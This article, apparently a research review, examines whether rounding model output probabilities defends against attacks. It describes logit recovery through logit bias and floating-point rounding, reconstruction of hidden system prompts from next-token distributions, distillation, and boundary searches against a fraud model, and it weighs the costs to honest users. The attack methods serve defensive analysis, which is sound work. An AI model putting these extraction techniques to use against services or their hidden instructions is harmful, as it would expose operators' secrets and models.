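The leak occurs because floating-point numbers are unevenly spaced. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are about 0.0000019 apart, and the spacing doubles between 32 and 64. When the service adds a bias to a logit, the computer rounds the sum to the nearest available number, so the result depends on the logit's actual size.

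In Chen and Gong's example, the logit pairs (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) both have a gap of 2, so they give identical probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and about 4.0000014 to the second's.

| | Logits 30 and 28 | Logits 29.875 and 27.875 |
|---|---|---|
| First token with its bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token, before rounding | 32.0000014 | 31.8750014 |
| Second token, after rounding | 32 | 31.8750019 |
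| Result | Tie | Second token wins |

If the service breaks ties in favour of the first token, its choice reveals which pair of logits it has. By repeating such tests, an attacker can find two logits exactly in at most 52 queries, provided the attacker knows roughly what range the logits fall in and the service computes the same logits each time. An attacker who also knows the gaps between logits can then calculate all the others from one exact value.

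The attack recovered exact values for all 128 test prompts on each of three widely used programs for running language models. It took 118 queries per prompt on average, including the search for the right range. It also worked when the model computed its logits at 16-bit precision, as long as the service added the bias at 32-bit precision. An attacker who knew about the lower precision needed fewer queries, because there were fewer possible values.

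Chen and Gong tested small public models on their own computers. Commercial services process prompts in batches of varying size, which can slightly change the logits. When Chen and Gong changed the batch size for two of their models, the exact logits they recovered changed for 15 of 16 prompts. How often the leak occurs in commercial services is unknown.

The missing constant is mainly useful for extracting the final layer more completely. On a model with a 512-token vocabulary, finding the constant took only about 2% of the queries, and finding the gaps took almost all the rest.

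Rounding the returned probabilities doesn't affect this attack, because it uses only the chosen tokens. The service can instead subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. Both pairs in the example then become (0, −2), and no later query can distinguish them. In tests with specially chosen biases, this removed all 2,578 differences that had revealed the constant, while subtracting the largest value after adding the bias removed none. The change had little effect on customers and didn't alter the chosen token for any of 9,216 randomly generated sets of biases.

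### Recovering a hidden prompt

Many companies put secret instructions before a customer's message. These instructions affect the probabilities of the next token, so an attacker may be able to recover the instructions from those probabilities.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities that a Llama 2 model gave to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary after that prompt. They used about 2.3 million prompts. The second model recovered 27% of new prompts word for word, and 23% for the chat version of Llama 2.

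Much of the information is in the many tiny probabilities. Morris and colleagues replaced one word in a passage with a synonym and measured how the model's later predictions changed. The overall difference in the distribution, which depends mostly on likely tokens, shrank with distance from the replaced word, but many of the stored digits still differed. When they gave the second model only the K largest probabilities, it did poorly until K was almost the size of the whole vocabulary.

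Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues showed in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) that an attacker needs far fewer probabilities. All the information in an output comes from the h numbers that enter the final layer, so the log-probabilities of slightly more than h tokens are enough. For GPT-3.5, they estimated that an attacker would need about 4,600 tokens instead of 100,277. The attacker can choose the tokens at random, though most will have tiny probabilities.

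Nazir and colleagues used the savings to collect probabilities at many steps as the model generated its reply. Their method exactly recovered 24% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat with one step, about the same as before, and 51% with 64 steps. On a separate set of programming prompts, it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

Attackers usually want hidden system messages, which were much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. A score for how many of the right tokens appeared in the reconstruction was 89% on ordinary prompts, but 38% and 34% on two collections of system messages. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised these scores to 51% and 44%.

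Neither paper tested rounding. Rounding ordinary probabilities to two decimals should make reconstruction much worse, because it sets nearly the whole tail to zero. Rounding log-probabilities would preserve more of the tail. In both cases, an attacker who can set logit biases could recover the lost precision.

Morris and colleagues recommend withholding token probabilities and setting the temperature to zero, but they also describe a logit-bias attack that works under those conditions, so the operator would have to remove logit bias as well. Even then, the generated text can reveal a prompt. In tests by Nazir and colleagues, an earlier method that used only the model's replies recovered 21% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly.

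### How much the top K reveal

Without logit bias, an attacker sees only the top K tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much this leaves unknown in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*. If the service returns ordinary log-probabilities, the attacker can subtract the sum of the listed probabilities from one to get the total probability of the hidden tokens, but can't tell how that total is divided among them. For the model they tested, the hidden total averaged 17.6% when K was 20.

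Rounding adds little to this uncertainty. Rounding log-probabilities to the nearest 0.01 changes each listed probability by at most about 0.5%, so the attacker would still know the hidden share to within about 0.4 percentage points. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 could raise this error to about 4 points.

The attacker knows less if the service returns scores that are correct only relative to one another. The hidden tokens could then all have scores as high as the lowest one listed, τ. With a vocabulary of V tokens, their largest possible share is

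(V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

where Z is the sum of e raised to each listed score. For K = 20, this averaged 91%.

Nie and colleagues then measured how much of a model's skill an attacker could copy. They trained a small language model on school maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. The attacker started with the original model and tried to reproduce the improvement. Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model trained to write short programs, which had improved from 2% to 29%.

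| What the attacker trains on | Share of maths improvement recovered | Share of programming improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 scores | 12% | 46% |
| All scores | 56% | 44% |
| Generated answers | 96% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the attacker collected scores for existing text and didn't see the model's own answers. On maths, hiding all but the top 20 scores made a large difference, but the attacker could recover almost everything by training on 2,000 of the model's worked solutions. On programming, hiding the other scores made no clear difference.

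The 12% result may understate what an attacker could do with the top 20 scores. The training method rescaled the listed probabilities to sum to 1 and ignored the probability of all other tokens, although earlier research had found that copying worked better with an added entry for "all other tokens". Another version of the attack recovered 28% of the maths improvement from top-20 scores on unrelated encyclopedia text. However, the attacker had the advantage of starting from the same base model as the target.

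The attacker's model could match the target's probabilities closely without copying its skill. Given all the scores for the maths problems, it closed 99% of the measured gap between its probabilities and the target's, but recovered only 56% of the improvement. The worked solutions showed the steps from a question to its answer, which the scores for existing text did not.

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2026 also relied on text or reasoning produced by the two companies' models, so rounding token probabilities would not have affected them.

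## What honest users lose

How much an honest customer loses from rounding depends on what they do with the probabilities. Someone who only wants the most likely class may lose nothing, while someone who acts on small risks can lose most of the value of the service. Average errors can hide this difference. In the weight-recovery experiments, rounding to 8 bits changed the outputs by only about 0.1% on average, but that average doesn't measure whether any customer's decision would have changed.

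### The predicted class

Rounding lowers accuracy only when the service doesn't send the predicted class and customers have to guess between tied classes.

With two classes and one decimal, a tie means both probabilities were between 0.45 and 0.55. Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If the exact probabilities are evenly spread over this range, a customer who saw them would pick the right class 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If 5% of inputs tie, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.1 percentage points.

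Jev, a commercial service, gives probabilities for a list of choices to two decimals. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) found that two or more choices tied for the top probability in 7 of 2,500 answers. Six of these ties came from a set of 500 questions with 50 possible labels. Accuracy on that set could range from 71.8% to 72.6%, depending on how a customer broke the ties.

### Brier score and log loss

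The Brier score measures the quality of the probabilities themselves. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the service reports r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable because the outcome is uncertain. Rounding a calibrated probability adds only the second term, the squared rounding error, which averages Δ²/12 if the errors are evenly spread.

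| Rounding step | Average rise in the Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000083 |
| 0.1 | 0.00083 |
| 0.25 | 0.0052 |

These amounts are small compared with the 0.25 scored by someone who answers 50% to every question. If the model isn't calibrated, rounding can move a probability towards the truth or away from it, so the score may improve.

Log loss is more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. A small rounding error raises the expected log loss by about

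(r − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

A rounding error of 0.004 adds about 0.00003 to the expected log loss when p is 0.5, but ten times as much when p is 0.024. These figures come from an approximation that breaks down close to 0 and 1, where rounding a probability to 0 can make the log loss infinite. The Brier score for one event can't exceed 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to an event that doesn't happen. The Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. If the model had output 0.996 and the service had rounded it to 1.00, the Brier score would have risen from 0.992 to 1, and the log loss from 5.5 to infinity.

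In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) tested Jev on 1,000 artificial problems whose exact probabilities they could calculate. In 20 of its 990 valid answers, Jev gave a probability of zero to an outcome that was possible. When Chen and Li drew one outcome at random for each problem, five of the draws were outcomes that Jev had given a probability of zero. Jev's internal probabilities aren't public, so it isn't clear how many of the zeros came from rounding.

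Rounding can also make a customer lose the whole answer if their software rejects probabilities that don't sum to one. Chen and Li's software ran this check and rejected 62 of Jev's answers to about 11,900 requests. In 57 of those, the total was off by no more than 0.01, which is consistent with rounding.

### When a small risk decides the action

Suppose a company loses $50 on average when a phishing message gets through, and pays $1 to have someone check a message before delivery. Checking is worthwhile when a message has more than a 2% chance of being phishing. Out of 1,000 messages, 900 have a 0.1% chance and 100 have a 4% chance.

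With exact probabilities or two decimals, the company checks the 100 riskier messages. With one decimal, all 1,000 messages round to 0.0, so it has to check all of them or none.

| What the company does | Cost of checking | Expected phishing losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the 100 riskier messages | $100 | $45 | $145 |
| Checks nothing | $0 | $245 | $245 |
| Checks everything | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

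Rounding to one decimal therefore raises the company's costs by at least 69%, but it raises the average Brier score by only about 3%, from 0.00474 to 0.00490.

The Brier score barely changes because a rounding error changes a decision only if the customer's threshold lies between the true probability and the reported one. When the service reports 4% as 0, only customers with thresholds below 4% are affected. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score is equivalent to averaging the cost of wrong decisions evenly over all thresholds. A serious loss at a threshold of 2% therefore makes little difference to the score, because the average also includes every threshold from 4% to 100%.

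Log loss is a similar average, but it weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)). A threshold of 2% counts about 13 times as much as one of 50%, so log loss is a better guide for customers who act on small risks. But because it is still an average, a customer with one threshold needs to know how much rounding worsens decisions at that threshold.

A model's Brier score can improve while some users' decisions get worse, as Chen and Li found in an experiment that didn't involve rounding. They changed the order and the codes of the "yes" and "no" options in their questions to a small language model, which improved its Brier score by 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 2. Decisions improved for most of the simulated users but got worse for those who accepted the model's answer only when the model gave it a probability of at least 98%.

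### Ranking cases and choosing a cut-off

Some customers use the probabilities only to rank messages, for example to check the riskiest first. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen phishing message scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Rounding never reverses the order of two messages, but it can turn a correctly ordered pair into a tie. In the example above, rounding to one decimal gives every message the same probability, so AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.5.

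Ties also restrict customers who let a model handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-32B to judge whether film reviews were positive and to state its confidence as a percentage. It used only eight different values, and more than half of its stated confidences were 95%.

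When the least confident 23.6% of reviews were sent to people, the model was 97.9% accurate on the rest. A customer who needed 98% accuracy would have had to send 39.7%, because there was no cut-off in between. Merdjanovska and colleagues also calculated a finer score from the probabilities of the digits in the model's stated confidence. With this score, the customer could have reached 98% by sending 28.1%.

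Comparing 39.7% with 28.1% may overstate the loss from coarse rounding, since the finer score uses additional information from the model. The increase from 23.6% to 39.7% comes entirely from having so few cut-offs.

Coarse scores can look better in tests than they are in use. Researchers often compare confidence scores by plotting accuracy against the share of cases rejected and measuring the area under the curve. Joining the points with straight lines gives a coarse score credit for cut-offs that don't exist. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five kinds of score, including one that took four answers from the model and counted how many agreed. That score ranked first when they joined the points with straight lines and last when they used steps.

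*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) found similar coarseness in 25 combinations of language model and dataset. The models' stated confidences generally ranked cases well, but the median number of usable cut-offs was only six. Asking for three decimals made the ranking worse in all six combinations tested, because the extra digits were noise. Returning more digits therefore helps customers only if those digits carry information.

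Token probabilities contain this information, but many of them are close to 1, where rounding removes it. Sun and colleagues could get token probabilities from two models, and 65% to 94% of the confidences were above 0.99. They then assumed that an operator could set cut-offs only in steps of about 0.005 and would accept an error rate of at most 5%. Under these assumptions, the operator could automate no more than 5% of cases with GPT-4o-mini.

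Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before converting them to probabilities, spread out the values near 1. This raised the share of cases the operator could automate to between 63% and 75%, depending on the dataset. Scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so it would not have helped an operator who could set exact cut-offs, which means the whole loss came from coarse rounding near 1.

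A prediction service would have to apply this scaling before it rounds, because a customer who recalibrates the rounded probabilities still can't separate two cases that were rounded to the same value.

Confidence scores with more levels are not always more informative. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared the confidence of three small models that graded students' work. The model with only three distinct confidence values was the worst at separating its right grades from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.678. The model with the most values, 36, reached 0.757, while the best model had fewer values and reached 0.857.

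### Rare events

Rounding errors usually cancel when a customer adds up many probabilities, because some are upward and others downward. For rare events, they can all be downward. If a company receives 10,000 messages a day and each has a 0.4% probability of being phishing, it should expect about 40 phishing messages. Rounded to two decimals, each probability becomes 0.00, and so does the expected total.

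If the service rounds probabilities to one decimal place, it reports anything below 5% as 0.0. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) warns that confusing a one-in-twenty event with an impossible one can be harmful when some events matter more than others. Rounding log-probabilities instead avoids this problem.

### Combining and multiplying probabilities

A customer who averages the probabilities from several models reduces the rounding error if the errors are independent. But if three filters each round a message's 4% risk to 0.0, the average is also 0.0.

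Other methods of combining models can make rounding errors much worse. Suppose four models use independent evidence, and phishing and ordinary messages are equally common. The customer can then convert each probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)) and add the results. If three models give a message a 90% chance of being phishing and the fourth gives it 0.4%, the combined probability is about 75%. If the service rounds the fourth probability to 0.00, the converted value is minus infinity, and the combined probability is zero whatever the other three probabilities are.

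The same thing can happen when a customer splits one decision into stages. Joy asked Jev to choose a broad category for each request and then a specific label within every category, and multiplied the two probabilities. For a request for help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00 when asked directly. When asked for the category, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking", where the dataset puts bill payments, a probability of zero. The product for "pay bill" was therefore zero, and the final answer was "calculator".

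Rounding probably wasn't the main cause of this mistake, because even an unrounded probability below 0.005 for banking would have been too small for "pay bill" to win. Across the 1,000 requests in this dataset, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 68.1% when Joy used two stages, mostly because Jev's answers to the two kinds of question disagreed. But a customer who has other evidence for a label can use it to raise a small probability, which is impossible once that probability has been rounded to zero.

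Customers often multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a text to find the probability a language model assigns to the whole text. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.996, the text has a probability of about 0.13. If each token's probability is rounded to two decimal places, it becomes 1.00, and so does the product. A single probability rounded to 0.00 would make the product zero.

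Reporting log-probabilities to two decimals doesn't help for highly predictable tokens. The logarithm of 0.996 is about −0.004, which rounds to 0.00, so the total over 500 such tokens is off by 2.0. For less predictable tokens, the rounding errors vary in direction and mostly cancel. Over 500 of these tokens, the typical error in the total would be about 0.06, which changes the probability of the text by around 7%.

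### What happened when researchers rounded human forecasts

The best evidence on how rounding probabilities affects their accuracy comes from human forecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world politics, with questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 of the tournament's forecasts, made by 1,832 participants on 380 yes-or-no questions.

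Researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much this worsened the Brier score. They chose the number of bins to match how intelligence analysts express uncertainty, with seven for phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely", three for low, medium and high confidence, and two for statements such as "we judge that".

The table gives the median increase in the Brier score across questions. Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year.

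| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The best forecasters lost the most, because their original probabilities contained the most information. Their average losses were even larger, at 40%, 236% and 562%, since even a small error is a large percentage of a score close to zero.

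The Δ²/12 formula underestimates the losses. Given the average score of 0.153 for all forecasters, it predicts increases of about 1%, 6% and 14% for seven, three and two bins, but the actual average increases were 1.9%, 11.8% and 31.4%. One reason is that many forecasts were close to 0 or 1, far from the middle of a wide bin.

These losses don't transfer directly to a service that rounds probabilities to one decimal place. Suppose a superforecaster correctly gives an event a 99% chance. With seven equal bins, the midpoint of the top bin is about 93%, and reporting that raises the expected Brier score by 38%. Rounding to one decimal place gives 100%, which raises the expected Brier score by only 1% but makes the expected log loss infinite. A service that returns "low", "medium" or "high" is closer to what Friedman and colleagues tested.

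In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounding superforecasters' forecasts to seven bins worsened their scores by a median of 32% for the most extreme forecasts, those below 14% or above 86%, and by 1% for forecasts near 50%. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which forecasts mass killings, Friedman noted that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events.

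Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score. This would be expected if many forecasters were overconfident, because rounding to the middle of an end bin makes a forecast of 0 or 1 less extreme. A service that rounds 0.97 to 1.0 would instead make overconfidence worse.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins that didn't measurably worsen the median score. The average was 6.1 bins per question. For individual superforecasters it was 11.3, about the same as the 11 levels of one-decimal rounding. This is a lenient test, because a real loss that is too small to detect counts as no loss. The participants had also rounded their own forecasts, about three-quarters of them to multiples of 5%, so the data provide little evidence about the value of a second or third decimal.

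### Calibration

Customers can check calibration by grouping cases by reported probability and counting how often the event happened in each group. Rounding makes this easier because each level has more cases, but it can also hide a fault in the model.

Rounding can hide calibration errors from customers. Suppose a filter gives half of a group of messages a phishing probability of 0.66 and the other half 0.74, but 80% of the first half and 60% of the second are actually phishing. The filter has ranked the two halves in the wrong order. At one decimal, both probabilities become 0.7, which matches the 70% of all the messages that are phishing, so the customer concludes that the filter is well calibrated. With the exact values, they could have found the error and corrected for it.

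Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that replacing each output with the average output in its bin never increases the calibration error and often makes it look smaller. In an extreme case, a model can appear perfectly calibrated when its true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

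Binning can also improve calibration if the operator chooses the reported values well. In histogram binning, the operator collects cases with known outcomes, sorts them into bins by the model's probability, and reports the observed frequency in each bin. If 63% of the messages in the 0.7 bin turn out to be phishing, the service returns 0.63 for that bin. The number of possible answers stays the same, so the limit on how many bits each answer can carry doesn't change.

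Estimating these frequencies takes a lot of data. With 100 known outcomes in a bin where the true rate is 70%, the observed frequency is typically off by 4 or 5 percentage points, and every additional bin needs its own outcomes. Kumar and colleagues therefore first use all the data to fit a smooth curve that converts the model's probabilities into better calibrated ones. They then sort the results into bins with equal numbers of cases and report the curve's average in each bin. The curve's values vary much less within a bin than the outcomes, which are all 0 or 1, so fewer cases give a reliable average. With 100 bins, this method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning on CIFAR-10 and one-fifth as large on ImageNet.

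Good calibration doesn't restore the distinctions that rounding removed. In the example of the company with a 2% threshold, the observed frequency for the 0.0 level would be about 0.5%. If the service reported 0.5% instead of zero, the company would correctly expect about five phishing messages in every thousand, but it still couldn't tell which 100 messages to check.

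## Choosing the number of levels

An operator should choose how coarsely to round by starting from what customers do with the probabilities, not from a number of decimals. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. List the decisions customers make and find the coarsest output that supports all of them.
2. Measure the most worrying attack with full precision and again with labels only.
3. Test several settings in between against an attacker who knows about the rounding.
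4. Convert each result into the number of queries the attack needs.
5. Compare that number with the queries an attacker can actually send.

### Start from the customers' decisions

Suppose a company sells a fraud model to online shops. The model is a logistic regression with 100 features, such as the payment amount and the age of the buyer's account, and it returns the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Shops ask the buyer for a code sent by text message if the probability is at least 2%, and hold the payment for manual review if it is at least 20%.

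The last column of the table gives the fewest queries that could recover all 101 parameters to 20 bits each, calculated from the bits per answer as before.

| Output | Bits per answer | Decision at 2% | Decision at 20% | Fewest queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decimals, 101 levels | 6.7 | Moves to 1.5% or 2.5% | Moves to 19.5% or 20.5% | 304 |
| One decimal, 11 levels | 3.5 | Lost | Moves to 15% or 25% | 584 |
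| Three bands, cut at 2% and 20% | 1.6 | Kept | Kept | 1,275 |
| Label only, cut at 50% | 1.0 | Lost | Lost | 2,020 |

The three bands work better for these shops than 101 levels do and reveal less than a quarter as many bits. People tend to choose round numbers as thresholds, but ordinary rounding puts bin edges halfway between round numbers. A reported 0.02 can mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, which falls on both sides of a 2% threshold. An operator who wants to keep two decimals can fix this by always rounding down, so that 0.02 means at least 2% and less than 3%.

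If some shops also act at 10%, the operator needs a fourth band, which raises the limit to 2 bits, still well below the 3.5 bits of one-decimal rounding. The operator can report the observed fraud rate in each band to shops that forecast their losses.

### Measure the gap before rounding

Rounding can't hinder a well-designed attack more than removing the probabilities would, because the attacker can always ignore the rounded values and use only the label. If an attack works about equally well with exact probabilities and with labels alone, no choice of rounding step will help against it.

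Wang and colleagues found no such gap in one of their experiments, where surrogates reached 60.5% accuracy whether they were trained on exact scores or on labels. Labels may have been enough because the attacker had 25,000 images from the same collection as the target's training data. In the ModelGuard tests, where attackers used photographs from other collections, the gap ranged from 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR10 to 18 on CUB200.

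An operator can then calculate how much of the gap a given rounding step closes. Rounding to one decimal closed 17% to 29% of it in the ModelGuard tests and at most 16% in the QUEEN tests. For the membership attack by Shokri and colleagues, it closed 12% on the purchase data and 20% on the hospital-stay data. In all these tests, attackers kept most of the advantage that exact probabilities gave them over labels alone.

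This comparison also shows when a test used too weak an attack. On CUB200, a surrogate trained with D-DAE, a network that tries to undo the defence, reached 46.1% against one-decimal rounding, while the best attack using only labels reached 53.3%. An operator who tested only D-DAE would have concluded that rounding protects better than returning no probabilities, which is impossible if the attacker picks the stronger attack.

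For the fraud model, the useful minimum is the three bands, not the label at 50%. A fraudster who attempts a payment can see whether the shop asks for a code or holds the payment, so the shop's response reveals the band even if the service hides everything else.

### What rounding has stopped so far

The next table collects the results for each attack. "Not tested" means that the experiments described earlier did not cover the case.

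| Attack | Where rounding weakened it | Did an adapted attack recover? | With labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving for a softmax model's parameters | Two or three decimals | Not tested | Similar copies for about 100 times the queries |
| Copying a decision tree | Three or four decimals for four of six trees, two for the others | Not tested | Not tested |
| Training a surrogate image classifier | One decimal, by 0 to 5 points | Partly | 2 to 18 points less accurate than with full precision |
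| Recovering a small ReLU network (Noman and colleagues) | Raw output, step of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes, usually up to a step of 8 × 10⁻⁶ | Possible on other small networks, with billions of queries |
| Recovering weight directions in a transformer block | Raw output, step of 0.0001 | Yes, almost fully | Not tested |
| Membership inference on 100-class models | One decimal, by 2 or 3 points | Not tested | 66% and 73% correct, down from 92% and 83% |
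| Reconstructing a face from confidences | Step of 0.05 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Inferring another organisation's data | One decimal stopped equation-solving | A different attack was hardly affected | Not tested |
| Rebuilding a face from match scores | No figure for the ordinary search | Yes, at all three steps | Template recovered in 10,000 to 11,000 attempts |
| Getting a picture misclassified | Not tested | Not tested | Thousands of queries instead of dozens |
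| Recovering a language model's logits | Not tested | Yes, by ignoring the probabilities | 18 bits per logit for about 15 times the queries |

Wherever researchers tried another attack designed for less precise outputs, it recovered at least part of what the attacker had lost to rounding. Rounding looked most effective in the rows on decision trees and face reconstruction, but nobody tried such an attack there. An operator should treat the rounding steps in those rows as starting points for a test, not as safe settings.

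A test needs to include the adaptations that have worked elsewhere: searching for bin edges, comparing inputs that are further apart, training on estimates of the exact answers and, if the service adds randomness, averaging repeated answers.

### Steps on different scales

A rounding step that protects one kind of output may not protect another. Suppose the fraud company reads that rounding probabilities to two decimals hindered an attack, so it rounds its logits to two decimals. At a risk of 2%, a step of 0.01 in the logit changes the probability by only about 0.0002. The company would release scores about 50 times as precise as the probabilities in the test.

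The effect of a rounding step also depends on the size of the model's raw outputs. Noman and colleagues used a fixed step at each setting, and their average errors imply that their networks' outputs were typically around 1 or 2. If another network's outputs are typically around 100, the same step preserves 50 to 100 times as much relative precision. An operator who borrows a result should at least divide the step by the typical output size first.

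It also matters to check a paper's stated safe range against its results. Noman and colleagues' abstract gives the safe range as 18 bits or fewer, but their attack succeeded in five of six runs at 18 bits.

### Compare queries with the budget

With exact probabilities, an attacker needs 101 queries to solve for the fraud model's parameters. With three bands, a practical attack needs about 2,020, as the next example shows. Rounding therefore changes the outcome only if the attacker can send at least 101 queries but fewer than about 2,020.

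OWASP suggests limiting the query rate so that attacks take longer. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours at one query per minute. At that rate, the attack on the fraud model would take under two hours with exact probabilities and about 34 hours with bands. But a shop with 5,000 payments a day couldn't work under such a limit. If each shop were allowed 5,000 queries a day, an attacker posing as a shop would finish the attack on the first day, with either exact probabilities or bands.

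Query limits do little against some attacks, however finely or coarsely the probabilities are rounded. OWASP estimates that evasion and model inversion typically take thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model, but membership inference can take just one. An attacker who builds adversarial inputs on a similar model doesn't need to query the target until the inputs are ready.

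The budget also has to cover every account the attacker controls. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of copying campaigns that sent more than 16 million queries from about 24,000 accounts. That averages about 670 queries per account, so a limit of 1,000 each would have let most of that traffic through if the attackers used the accounts evenly. MITRE recommends combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas and watching for attackers who rotate accounts.

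### Searching for the edges of the bands

An attacker can find each band edge by repeatedly halving the search range. Suppose the risk rises with the payment amount, and a fraudster wants to know the largest payment that won't trigger a code. There are about a million whole-cent amounts between $10 and $10,000, so 20 queries are enough to find the exact one. This band edge is particularly useful to the fraudster because it is also the shop's decision threshold.

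An attacker who can set all 100 features freely can recover the parameters in the same way. A payment exactly on the 2% edge has a logit of ln(0.02 / 0.98), or −3.892, and one on the 20% edge has a logit of −1.386. Each point found on the first edge therefore gives a linear equation:

w_1 x_1 + … + w_100 x_100 + b = −3.892

Equations from one edge determine the weights only up to a common scale, for the same reason that labels do. The attacker therefore needs 100 suitable points on one edge and one on the other to fix the scale. At 20 halvings per point, this takes 2,020 queries, plus a few to find starting points on either side of the edges.

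Using fewer levels helps by removing attacks that exploit the extra levels to succeed with fewer queries. As with ordinary rounding, it doesn't increase the number of queries each search needs.

Withholding the edge values doesn't help much either, because a fraudster needs only a copy that sorts payments into the same bands.

The search leaves a trace when the service returns bands, because the attacker sends 101 groups of increasingly similar payments. With exact probabilities, the attacker can instead send 101 unrelated payments that look like ordinary traffic. OWASP recommends looking for such clusters across a time window, not only among consecutive requests, because attackers can mix their probes with unrelated queries. Some legitimate customers also test a service systematically, so the operator should expect false alarms.

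If each shop could set its own thresholds, an attacker could resubmit the same payment with different thresholds and learn its probability to within about a millionth after 20 changes. Logit bias makes the same attack possible on language models. The operator can prevent this by keeping the thresholds fixed or by letting shops change them only rarely.

### Other defences at the same cost to users

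Published tests rarely compare defences at equal loss to honest users. For the fraud model, we can compare them this way by requiring that every shop still makes both decisions correctly. Any output that allows this also reveals which of the three bands a payment belongs to, so no alternative can reveal less than the bands without making some decisions worse. Each alternative does better in some setting, however.

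Added noise changes decisions near the thresholds. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the service will report a payment with a 2.5% risk as below 2% about 16% of the time. Noise that never moves a reported risk across a threshold avoids this, but it hides no more than returning only the band would.

Noise can hurt customers more than attackers. At the mildest noise setting that Wang and colleagues tested on image classifiers, the service's accuracy fell by 3.3 points, while the attackers' surrogate models lost at most 1.9. Rounding to one decimal leaves the service's labels unchanged and lowers most surrogates' accuracy by about a point, so it is a better trade-off than noise if everyone receives the same output.

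Noise works best when the operator sends it only to suspicious accounts and can tolerate large errors there. Wang and colleagues trained three small language models on a larger model's scores for 12,042 multiple-choice questions. All three improved when the scores had no added noise, but two ended up slightly worse than before training when there was enough noise to remove a quarter of the larger model's accuracy. A customer whom the operator wrongly suspects gets the same less accurate answers, and the errors are more common on difficult inputs. For image classification at that setting, noise changed 73% of labels among the fifth of inputs the model was least sure about, compared with 43% overall.

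**Top-K truncation** hides nothing in the fraud model's output, because the model has only two classes and either probability determines the other. It suits models with many classes when customers need only the top few, and there it can remove more bits than rounding.

**Order-preserving perturbation** can preserve either the order of the classes within one answer or the order of payments across answers. PRIVEE does the first, which for the fraud model reveals only whether fraud is more likely than not. An operator could do the second by passing every probability through the same secret increasing function. A shop that checks its 50 riskiest payments each day would still pick the same 50, whereas three bands would leave many payments tied. But a fraudster could still see which of two versions of a payment scored lower. If the shop can submit the day's payments together, the operator would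 reveal less by returning only the 50 to check.

**Label-only access** is the best choice when all customers make the same single decision. If every shop acted only at 2%, the operator could put the label's boundary there and return one bit with no loss. The three bands do the same for two decisions, and both methods are vulnerable to attackers who search for boundaries.

### What official guidance recommends

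In its ATLAS entry on obscuring the outputs of predictive models, revised in July 2026, MITRE advises operators to return only what the application requires. This may mean withholding confidence scores, logits or class rankings, or making them less precise. OWASP gives similar advice and asks operators to check the effect on both the model's usefulness and attacks, but neither organization recommends a number of levels.

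A requirement statement from HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, also calls for operators to make outputs less precise, for example by omitting or rounding confidence, and to make the classes less specific. An image service might return "bird" instead of one of 200 species, which would remove far more information than dropping a decimal place. The statement sets no minimum rounding step, so a service that went from 16 digits to 5 would appear to satisfy the part about precision.

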